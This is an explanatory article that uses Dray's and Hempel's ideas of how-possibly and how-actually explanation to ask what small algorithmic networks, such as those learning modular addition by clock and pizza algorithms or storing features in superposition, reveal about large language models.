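# How-possibly and how-actually explanations from small algorithmic networks

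## Possible and actual explanations of what a neural network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out how trained neural networks produce their outputs by examining and altering their internal workings. Much of its most detailed work concerns small algorithmic networks, which have at most a few layers and which researchers train on a single, exactly defined artificial task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are far bigger and learn from enormous quantities of text. Whether findings about the small networks explain anything about the large ones is partly a question for philosophers of science, who debated versions of it decades before such networks existed.

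Suppose someone asks a language model which month comes six months after August, and the model answers "February". August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which wraps around to 2 because a year has 12 months. This is called modular addition. Some small networks trained on such sums represent each number as an angle on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and add the angles. Does that explain why the language model answered "February"?

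Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Here the explanandum is the model's answer and the proposed explanans is the rotation. A how-actually explanation describes what actually brings about the explanandum. A how-possibly explanation describes a way it could come about, without claiming that it came about that way. One explanandum can have many how-possibly explanations. Philippe Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, gives the disappearance of the Neanderthals as an example. Some researchers cite competition with modern humans, and others cite changes in the environment. There is only one how-actually explanation, though it may combine several of these factors.

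### Dray's fielder and Hempel's teaspoon

The phrase "how-possibly" goes back to William Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), which introduced it with an example from baseball. A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, described a long fly ball heading high up the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how this was possible. The fielder had run up the ladder to the scorekeeper's platform at the rear of centre field.

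The listeners had good reason to believe the announcer and good reason to think the catch impossible. Learning about the ladder removes the second reason. It does not show that the fielder was bound to catch the ball, what the fielder's motives were, or how often fielders make such catches. Dray called an account of why something had to happen a "why-necessarily" explanation, and was arguing against philosophers who held that every proper explanation derives an event from general laws. He maintained that mentioning the ladder completely answers the question "how could that have happened?", and that anyone who then demands sufficient conditions is asking a different question.

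In this example, the ladder was really there and the fielder climbed it. Verreault-Julien notes in the doctoral thesis *Understanding With Models* that Dray required a how-possibly explanation to cite an actual condition. If the ladder had been merely conjectured, the explanation would have counted only as a "possible explanation how-possibly".

Carl Hempel was the leading defender of the view that Dray attacked. In the main model in Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises state particular facts and general laws, and whose conclusion describes what is to be explained. The explanation is true if its premises are true, and the available evidence may confirm it more or less strongly. A *potential* explanation is any argument of this form, whether or not its premises are true. Hempel's example is the phlogiston theory, which held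 that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists discarded the theory, but it provided a potential explanation of certain aspects of combustion.

Hempel also answered Dray directly, using the example of a friend who reports that a teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. This puzzles a listener who believes that metal does not melt at so low a temperature. It may be enough to reply that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, do melt at the temperature of hot punch. A full explanation must also establish that this spoon was one of the Wood's alloy spoons that practical jokers use. Hempel attributed the difference to what the questioner happens to believe, and did not think it marked a separate logical kind of explanation.

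Neither philosopher had neural networks in mind, but the teaspoon example fits the month question well. Knowing that some networks add by rotation does not settle whether the language model does, just as knowing that some metals melt in hot punch does not settle what the friend's spoon is made of.

Later philosophers have often conflated the two notions. Verreault-Julien observes that several of them used Dray's phrase to mean Hempel's potential explanation, so "how-possibly" came to mean an account that has the right form but lacks supporting evidence. That is close to the usual sense today. Dray's original idea, the removal of an apparent impossibility, is still useful because part of what puzzles people about neural networks is how they could do what they do at all.

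### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard example in this literature comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) studies how individual choices can divide a population. In a common version, which Verreault-Julien describes, agents of two types live on the squares of a checkerboard, where each can have up to eight neighbours. An agent is content if at least 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own type, which means three out of eight when all the surrounding squares are occupied. A discontented agent moves to a square where the condition holds. Its move may leave old or new neighbours discontented, and they then move too. The board ends up segregated, although no agent wanted more than a modest share of neighbours of its own type. Hayes (2013) reports a similar result with a different threshold, in which families who would be happy with an even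 mix end up in enclaves where about 80 percent of their neighbours are of the same race.

Schelling's checkerboard model shows that mild preferences can produce segregation on this scale, which many people had thought required strong discriminatory preferences. Since both can produce the same pattern, a city's segregation alone is not enough to infer that its residents have strong preferences. Schelling's earlier memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), had already considered how far residents' preferences can be inferred from segregation.

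Schelling's model does not establish whether mild preferences segregated Chicago. Its board leaves out incomes, housing policy and discrimination by institutions. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model "extremely beautiful" but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. The two judgements are compatible. To learn what happened in one city, a researcher would need evidence from that city, such as what its residents wanted, who moved and why, and what the law and the banks allowed.

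Verreault-Julien points out that the checkerboard fits Dray's definition awkwardly, since nobody had doubted that cities could be segregated. The doubt was about the cause. The month question is similar. Language models can clearly answer it, but one might doubt that a network that learned to predict text could do so by anything resembling arithmetic.

### The parts of a language model

To look for such arithmetic, researchers have to know what they can observe in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers with access to a network can read every number in it exactly, repeat any run perfectly and intervene at any point, but may still have no idea what algorithm it follows.

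A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *weights* are the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. The calculation runs through a series of *layers*, each using the results of earlier ones. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of activations, called the *residual stream*, at each token's position. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the residual stream to an addressable memory because the components of each layer read from it and write their results back into it.

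Two kinds of component read from and write to the stream. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. *Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons* work within a single position. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers there and applies a simple non-linear function to it, such as one that turns negative values into zero. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into *logits*, raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the network makes it as the next token.

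In any transformer that answers the month question correctly, attention heads must bring together information about "six" and "August", and something must raise the logit of "February" above those of the other eleven months. These requirements leave open what calculation happens in between.

Researchers describe that calculation in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, a feature might be that a word is the name of a month. Many researchers also call the direction itself a feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise this usage in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and want researchers to distinguish the content of a representation (here, the property) from its vehicle (the direction). A *circuit* is a set of connected components that turns some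 features into others to perform a recognisable task.

One well-studied circuit continues repeated phrases. For example, when a network processes the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer stores, at the position of "sat", the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer matches the current token to that stored information, attends to "sat", and raises the logit of "sat" as the next word. This is a *mechanism* in the philosophical sense, a set of parts and operations that together produce a behaviour.

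Finding information in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner offer the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. With the right apparatus one might recover the word from the ripples, and the pond would still make no use of it. Researchers therefore intervene, and a common way to do so is *activation patching*, which takes three steps:

1. They run the model on "The capital of France is", for which it outputs "Paris", and store its activations.
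2. They run it on "The capital of Germany is", for which it outputs "Berlin".
3. They run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those stored from the France prompt.

If the probability of "Paris" now rises sharply, that component carries information on which the answer depends. Researchers can map the circuit by repeating the procedure on each component. With months, the two prompts might ask for the month six months after August and six months after May, and researchers would test whether a patch changes the answer from "November" to "February". Success would locate components that carry the starting month, but would not yet show that they carry it as an angle.

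### Three things the rotation might explain

The discovery that small networks add by rotation could be used to explain three things, though not equally well: the behaviour of those small networks, what neural networks in general can do, and why a given large language model gives the answer it does.

The case for a how-actually explanation is strongest for the small networks themselves, because researchers traced the calculation inside them from input to output. If they traced it correctly, "it adds angles on a circle" is a how-actually explanation of why such a network gets its sums right. This holds even though the network is tiny and the task artificial, because the network is the thing being explained.

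Some sceptics about what networks in general can do have likened language models to giant lookup tables of memorised inputs and outputs. Millière and Buckner take the modular addition work as evidence against that view, since its results show that a transformer can learn a general, rule-like procedure. As in Dray's baseball story, one actual case is enough to remove the presumption that something could not happen.

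The case also goes some way towards explaining how something is possible, which *How to Explain How-Possibly* (Brainard, 2020) distinguishes from demonstrating that it is possible. Correct answers to unfamiliar sums would be enough for the demonstration, while the explanation comes from examining the network's internals. But this network trained only on sums, so the case shows only what is possible for a network trained that way. Millière and Buckner themselves warn that toy models may differ from large language models in design details, training objective, training data and size.

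On their own, the small networks give only a how-possibly explanation of the language model's answer, "February". Rotation would produce that answer, but so would a memorised table of month pairs, counting forward one month at a time, or adding 8 and 6 and subtracting 12. Williams and colleagues point out that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not show which one a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose steps match the model's internal steps. A how-actually explanation of the "February" answer must be of the second kind, and the evidence for it has to come from inside the language model.

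In Hempel's terms, rotation is a potential explanation of what the language model does, and further evidence could confirm it without changing the explanation itself. Some of that evidence might come from more small networks. If many of them learned rotation under varied conditions, the guess that the language model uses it too would be better supported. Someone would still have to test the language model directly.

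## How small networks learn modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a very small transformer performs addition modulo 113, its only task. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input was two numbers between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and the correct output was the remainder of their sum after division by 113. Nanda's team trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, going over the same pairs 40,000 times, and tested it on the rest.

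Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that 112 is next to 0 when the numbers wrap around, so the network had to learn any such order from the sums.

The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes, a delay that researchers call *grokking*. By then, it could no longer have been relying only on memorised sums.

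### Adding 8 and 6 on a clock face

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is now usually called the clock algorithm. It is easiest to follow with a modulus of 12, where 8 + 6 = 2, just as six months after August is February.

**Embedding.** The network's first weights map each number to a point on a circle. If each step is 30 degrees, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. The network represents each point with two activations, the cosine and sine of its angle, which together are called a Fourier feature. These are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.

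**Adding the angles.** The attention heads and MLP neurons then produce the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Two identities from school trigonometry show how to get these from the values already present:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same point because it is one full turn past 60, so the remainder needs no separate calculation.

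**Scoring the answers.** Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. By another identity, this equals cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the final layers can compute the score as a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, are 30 degrees off and score 0.87, so it leads them by only 0.13.

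**Using several circles.** A second circle, with steps of 150 degrees, helps because it places numbers that are neighbours on the first circle far apart. The network adds the scores from both circles.

| Candidate answers | Steps away from 2 | Score at 30° a step | Score at 150° a step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
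| 5, 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 10 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7, 9 | 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The runners-up are now 0 and 4, and the right answer leads them by 1. Adding two scores together accounts for some of that increase, but the lead has also grown from 13 to 50 percent of the top score. Some choices of second circle would work less well. At 90 degrees a step, for example, 2, 6 and 10 all land on the same point.

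On a circle of frequency k for modulus n, each step is w = 360° × k/n, so the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go round the circle k times. A modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and the network relied on five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, one step is about 45 degrees. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a point on any of the circles.

### The evidence inside the network

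Nanda and colleagues looked for these circles in the network's weights and activations. Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a list with no pattern needs all of them. The network's embeddings had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

Working backwards from the output, they also found that the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55 percent of the size of these weights. Along the ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in the activations. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits.

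The individual neurons were nearly as regular. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula using the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

This shows only that the waves are present. They might have no effect on the outcome, like the block letters in Millière and Buckner's pond. Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the calculation and measuring the *loss*, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was probably noise. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the fitted formulas, the loss rose by 3 percent and accuracy did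 not change. When they erased the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

The middle of the calculation is less clear than the two ends. There is strong evidence that the network ends up with the sine and cosine of the summed angle, but the account of how it gets them is incomplete. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier online account of the same research, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) call the details of how the network multiplies sines and cosines "highly convoluted". *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the analysis never explained how the MLP neurons compute what the algorithm needs.

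### Checking the explanation stage by stage

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) sets out formal conditions that an explanation of this kind should meet. It treats the proposed explanation as a short program whose stages correspond to stages of the network, together with rules for translating activations into the program's quantities and back.

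Two of Palumbo and colleagues' four axioms require the translated activations after each stage to agree with what the program has computed. One tests each stage separately, starting from the network's own earlier results. The other tests the program run from the beginning, so small errors can build up. For the remaining two axioms, researchers replace a single stage of the network, or every stage up to some point, with the program's version and check whether the final answer stays the same. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study provided evidence like that required for single stages, but none for the cumulative versions.

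The clock algorithm passed all four tests. The estimated upper limit on the error rate was 0.000335, which is what about 8,900 trials with no mismatches would give.

However, this result depends on what counts as a match. Activations can take any value, so two are almost never exactly equal. For the stage that produces the sine and cosine of the summed angle, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as the same if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for that stage was 1, the worst possible.

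In the original study, the waves left between 2 and 7 percent of the variation unexplained. For a cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, this corresponds to typical errors of about 0.1 to 0.2. Errors that small can fail the strict standard, which requires all ten sines and cosines to match to one decimal place. The lenient standard is a more serious concern. It counts two states as the same whenever they lead to the same answer, so a very different mechanism might also pass. The substitution tests avoid this weakness because they put the program's own sines and cosines into the network, and the remaining layers turned them into the right answers. Together, the results support the clock algorithm as a how-actually explanation of why this network answers correctly, though not of the exact values of its activations.

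### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b. Most parts of a network only add their inputs, but attention can multiply, because it scales the information it carries by weights that depend on the input. To see what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every position the same weight. The first learned the clock algorithm. The second also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined the points differently.

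The Pizza algorithm averages the points for the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock face, the average of the points for 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 5 and 9 also add up to 2 modulo 12, and their average lies at the same angle, half of the way out. For 1 and 1, the average is directly opposite, at 30 degrees. The averages for all pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12 fall on a single line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the algorithm its name.

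To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle, since doubling either 210 or 30 degrees leads to 60 degrees, the position of 2. It can do this approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of MLP neurons can compute an absolute value. For 8 and 6, the simplest version of this method gives a point at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2.

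At a single frequency, the two algorithms give candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 2 and 8 average to the centre and so do 3 and 9, so a pizza network with only this circle could not distinguish their sums, which are 10 and 0. It could not compute the month six months after December either, because 0 and 6 are also opposite each other. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

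Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale where 0 means the distance explains all of the variation and 1 means it explains none. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also compared how the logits respond to a small change in the embedding of a with how they respond to a small change in the embedding of b. In a pizza network only the average of the two embeddings matters, so the two responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33 percent in the ordinary one.

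The clearest evidence came from reducing the embeddings to a single circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the logits, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network's overall accuracy fell to 33 percent, and to zero for pairs at particular distances, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91 percent. The ordinary network showed no such dependence on distance, and with three circles it got every sum right.

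Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention increased. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share. Some networks seemed to use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

By the researchers' measure, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that mastered the task had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the algorithms in these networks for later study. So small networks do not all learn rotation, even on this one artificial task, and small changes to the design were enough to produce a different mechanism.

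### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out the same procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem breaks a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, each number from 0 to 11 has a different pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 after both divisions. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12.

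Such sets, whose members share a remainder, are called cosets. They don't help when the modulus is a prime like 59 or 113, because it has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use "approximate cosets", looser sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. For example, take a neuron whose activation follows a wave that peaks when the answer is 2. The wave is positive for the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the circle with 30 degrees a step, and for 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9 on the circle with 150 degrees a step. Only 0, 2 and 4 are in both sets, and both waves are highest at 2. More circles would narrow the choice further.

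On this view, a network uses a few frequencies. At each frequency, it has neurons that respond to a range of answers including the right one, and it adds up the results. The clock and pizza algorithms differ only in how they compute the neurons' responses. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures.

They also calculated that the number of frequencies such a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of all others by a tenth of the top score. That fits well with the five that Nanda's team found.

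To test the idea, McCracken and colleagues trained clock and pizza transformers and MLP-only networks, with one to four layers and many moduli. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and in most settings replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to favour frequencies that produce exact cosets.

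MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception. They use every available frequency, whose number is about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces that number so much. The later layers of deeper transformers are another exception, because they need more complicated waves than the first layer.

The unified account leaves out whether a network multiplies or takes absolute values, so we cannot use it to predict that a pizza network will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. All networks that add correctly compute the same function, as would a complete table of sums. In more detail, clock and pizza networks both combine evidence from several circles, but only the clock network adds angles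 by multiplying sines and cosines. At a still finer level, two clock networks may use entirely different frequencies.

Each of these descriptions can be true of the same network, and which one to use depends on what is being explained. To explain why the network answers 2 and not 3, it may be enough to say that the network adds up scores from several circles. To explain why one network gives the correct answer a lower score for some pairs than for others, we need the extra factor in the pizza formula. Anyone who claims that a language model adds "in the same way" as a small network should therefore specify the level of description, because a coarser description makes the claim more likely to be true but explains less about the language model.

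### How training produces the circles

Knowing what a trained network does doesn't explain why training produces that behavior. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this question by training a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. By the end of training, each neuron's weights followed a wave of a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

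The weights start out random, so each neuron contains a mixture of every frequency. He and colleagues showed that, if the starting weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron at first grow independently of one another. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if the waves in the neuron's input and output weights start closer to the alignment the task requires. Growth accelerates, so a slight head start is enough for one frequency to dominate. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets. This process would explain why networks with the same design and the same data can end up with different frequencies.

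Their analysis also shows how unreliable neurons together produce a reliable answer. Each neuron adds some support for the right answer, along with errors that depend on where its wave peaks. If the peaks are spread evenly, most of the errors cancel out, which He and colleagues liken to a majority vote. In an idealised version of the network, two errors remain, at twice the first number and twice the second. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the correct answer, 14, scores highest, while 16 and 12 each score about half as much.

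The same research offers an explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the clock mechanism forms gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on new pairs jumps. The jump comes when *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removes what remains of the memorised sums. In He and colleagues' account, the network first memorises its training pairs using a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron while the strongest keeps growing, and in the last stage it slowly cleans up what is left.

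*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) questions how complete this account is, because the account describes the weights as waves from the outset and so assumes that this is the right description. The fact that a network can add using waves does not mean that training has to produce them. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistical properties of the training data.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that training a network with one neuron and no weight decay does not always lead to a single frequency. For some starting weights, the neuron switches off permanently during training, with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. An appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the neuron stays active but memorises just one sum. The result is narrow because a single neuron cannot learn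 modular addition anyway, and the proof shows that such failures have some chance of occurring, not that they are common. It does rule out the idea that the task alone forces every neuron towards a single frequency.

There is also some evidence that the waves appear in networks trained on slightly richer tasks than adding pairs of numbers. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a second-layer neuron in a small model trained on a compositional arithmetic task almost perfectly matches the wave predicted by earlier theory, at frequency 11. However, the model is still small and the task is still artificial.

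In a later self-review, posted beneath the online account, Nanda is proud of the work as proof that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, but argues that people often overrate it. Grokking is fragile, because the network generalises straight away with a little more data and only memorises with a little less. The techniques were specific to modular addition and "not very useful on real models", though Nanda still hoped they might be relevant to how language models add. Nanda adds that people underestimate how much harder real models are to interpret, even a one-layer language model.

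## How small networks store more features than dimensions

The modular addition network that Nanda's team studied had far more neurons than its five circles needed. Networks that process ordinary text or images seem to represent more features relative to their number of neurons. Many of their neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks in which they could observe this.

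A layer's dimensions are the numbers that make up its activations. In a layer with m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer stores m or fewer features, each can have its own direction at right angles to the rest, so reading one feature picks up nothing from the others. With more features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of others, which is called *interference*. If slight overlap is tolerable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with m.

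The toy network has to squeeze a list of n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore the original list. Each number in the list stands for the value of one feature, such as how strongly an image shows a floppy ear. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. When p is small, the features are called *sparse*. The network computes

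x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W turns the list x into m numbers, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i. Wᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, b adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a single feature, this becomes

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal and the second is interference from the others. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers assign to the feature:

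L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were, how important each one was, and the numbers of features and dimensions. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

### Two features in one dimension

The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store the features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The stored number is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

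If the features are 0.8 and 0, the stored number is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If they are 0 and 0.5, the stored number is −0.5 and the outputs are again correct. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the stored number is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both too low by 0.5. Whenever both features are active, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

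The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which is true when p is below 4/7. For features active 10 percent of the time, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with a dedicated dimension, about nine times as much. For features active 80 percent of the time, the loss is 0.213 with sharing and 0.107 with a dedicated dimension.

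This calculation compares only two fixed settings, so it does not find the full optimum. At p = 4/7, for example, increasing the magnitude of both shared weights from 1 to about 1.06 lowers the loss by 3 percent, because it makes up for some of the signal lost when both features are active. The threshold also depends on what values the features take. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze features that are either on or off. They compare sharing with a network that outputs zero for the missing feature, and find that sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 1/2. If that network outputs the mean instead, the threshold drops to 1/3.

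The ReLU is essential here. In the on-or-off case, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear read-out of the stored number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the unexplained share is p/(1 − p), or about 5 percent when p is 0.05. A researcher who tested this network with a linear read-out would therefore underestimate what it stores.

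### From dedicated to shared storage

In a larger experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, it always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in opposite pairs, and eventually all the features shared. Elhage and colleagues found similar results with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

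In a linear network, both positive and negative interference raise the loss, and this increase always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature. In a ReLU network with very sparse features, most inputs that contain any active feature contain just one. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, although it weakens the signal.

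To see how sudden the change is, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature was either not stored, stored alone in the dimension, or stored there with the first feature, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. They also calculated the loss for three fixed pairs of weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The pair with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. They compare this to a phase change such as water freezing.

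Some of that abruptness comes from comparing only three candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without a bias. It showed that along part of the boundary the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to the other, which explains a blurry region in the diagram of trained networks. McGrath also found a solution that the original comparison had missed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be roughly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so the network outputs the two features' average for both. If the features are equally important, the loss from averaging is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network dedicates its dimension to one feature and outputs the other feature's mean. Without a bias the network cannot output that mean, so the loss with a dedicated dimension is p/3 and averaging is better.

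Three outside groups reproduced the basic results. One of them, at Redwood Research, found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Sharing is therefore well established in these networks, but the point at which it begins depends on the design. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that sharing also occurs in much larger toy networks, with 10,240 features. In a weak regime, these networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions, and in a strong regime they represented all 10,240.

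### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, they form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. |Wᵢ|² is close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for a dropped one, so the sum of these values is roughly the number of features stored. Dividing 30 by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. This average fell as features became sparser, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. In that range, the features formed opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

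They also defined a measure for individual features:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a value of 1. If three features of length 1 point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, each has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so its value is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is two dimensions divided among three features. In the trained networks, the values clustered around a few such fractions.

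| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions can hold many of these shapes at once, each at right angles to the rest, so a feature interferes only with the others in its shape. Similar shapes appear in the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere.

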